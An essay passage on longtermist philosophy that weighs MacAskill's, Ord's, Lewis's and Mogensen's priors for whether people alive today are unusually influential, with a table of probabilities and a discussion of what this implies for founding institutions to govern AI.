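Some evidence does suggest that people alive today are unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single person can reach almost everyone and a given amount of money is a large share of the total. Growth is also exceptionally fast. Even at 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10¹⁹ economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy, so rapid growth must stop fairly soon. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he doesn't think the evidence shows that they are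 alive now.

### How much depends on the prior

According to a note in MacAskill's chapter, Toby Ord would instead use a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when the rate of an event is unknown. If a decisive event has not happened in n centuries, this prior gives it a 1/(2n + 2) chance of happening in the next century. That is about 1 in 200 if the record begins with farming, 100 centuries ago, and about 1 in 6,000 if it begins with the human species, 3,000 centuries ago. MacAskill objects that the answer depends too much on choices like the starting point. He adds that the same method would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past.

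Greg Lewis pointed out that people deciding whether to use their resources now or save them need only compare themselves with those they can pass resources to, perhaps over the next thousand years. If 100 billion people live in that time, the prior probability that any one of them is among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill builds a vast future into the claim, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because there might be no such future. The prior should be the average of 1/N over all the possible numbers of people N, not 1 divided by the average N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes

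0.1 × 1 million / 7.7 billion ≈ 1 in 77,000,

which is thirteen orders of magnitude above the prior for a trillion trillion people.

The table applies the same evidence to each of these priors. It assumes a Bayes factor of 1,000, ten times the level that counts as decisive.

| Assumption | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion | 1 in a thousand trillion |
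| A hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Only the next 100 billion people count | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 1.3% |
| Unknown rate, 3,000 centuries of record | 1 in 6,000 | 14% |
| Unknown rate, 100 centuries of record | 1 in 200 | 83% |

This range is enormous partly because the rows cover slightly different questions. The last two are about a decisive event in this century, and the others are about a person's rank among other people. Even so, people who agree completely about the evidence on AI could reasonably disagree about the conclusion.

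Mogensen's correction helps the case for preventing extinction much more than the case for lasting institutions. It raises the prior only through futures that end soon, in which no constitution or treaty survives. Anyone who claims that an early choice about AI will shape a long future still has to overcome MacAskill's low prior.

But MacAskill's comparison with medical trials understates how strong simple evidence can be. Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, so the next 10,000 years are only 1 in 100,000 of that time. He accepts that someone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls in these 10,000 years. That raises the odds by a factor of about 11,000. Spreading that 10% evenly over the 100 centuries gives this century a 0.1% chance. If the evidence about AI then favours this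 century by a factor of 100, the chance rises to about 9%.

Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear, and it is hard to apply to founding an institution. Writing a constitution for AI looks like spending because it uses power now, but it also looks like investing if its purpose is to leave later people better able to decide. If later people will know more, that is a reason to prefer institutions designed to help them decide, though their extra knowledge helps only if they can still change what they inherit.

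The debate about whether this is an unusually influential time concerns people alive today in general, but a few officials and executives have far more power over AI than everyone else. MacAskill similarly points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic couldn't use the opportunities of an influential time even if this were one. A president could have great long-run influence even in a century that was far from the most important. One decision would be enough if its effects were unlikely to be undone in any given year and other people would not have reached the same result soon afterwards.
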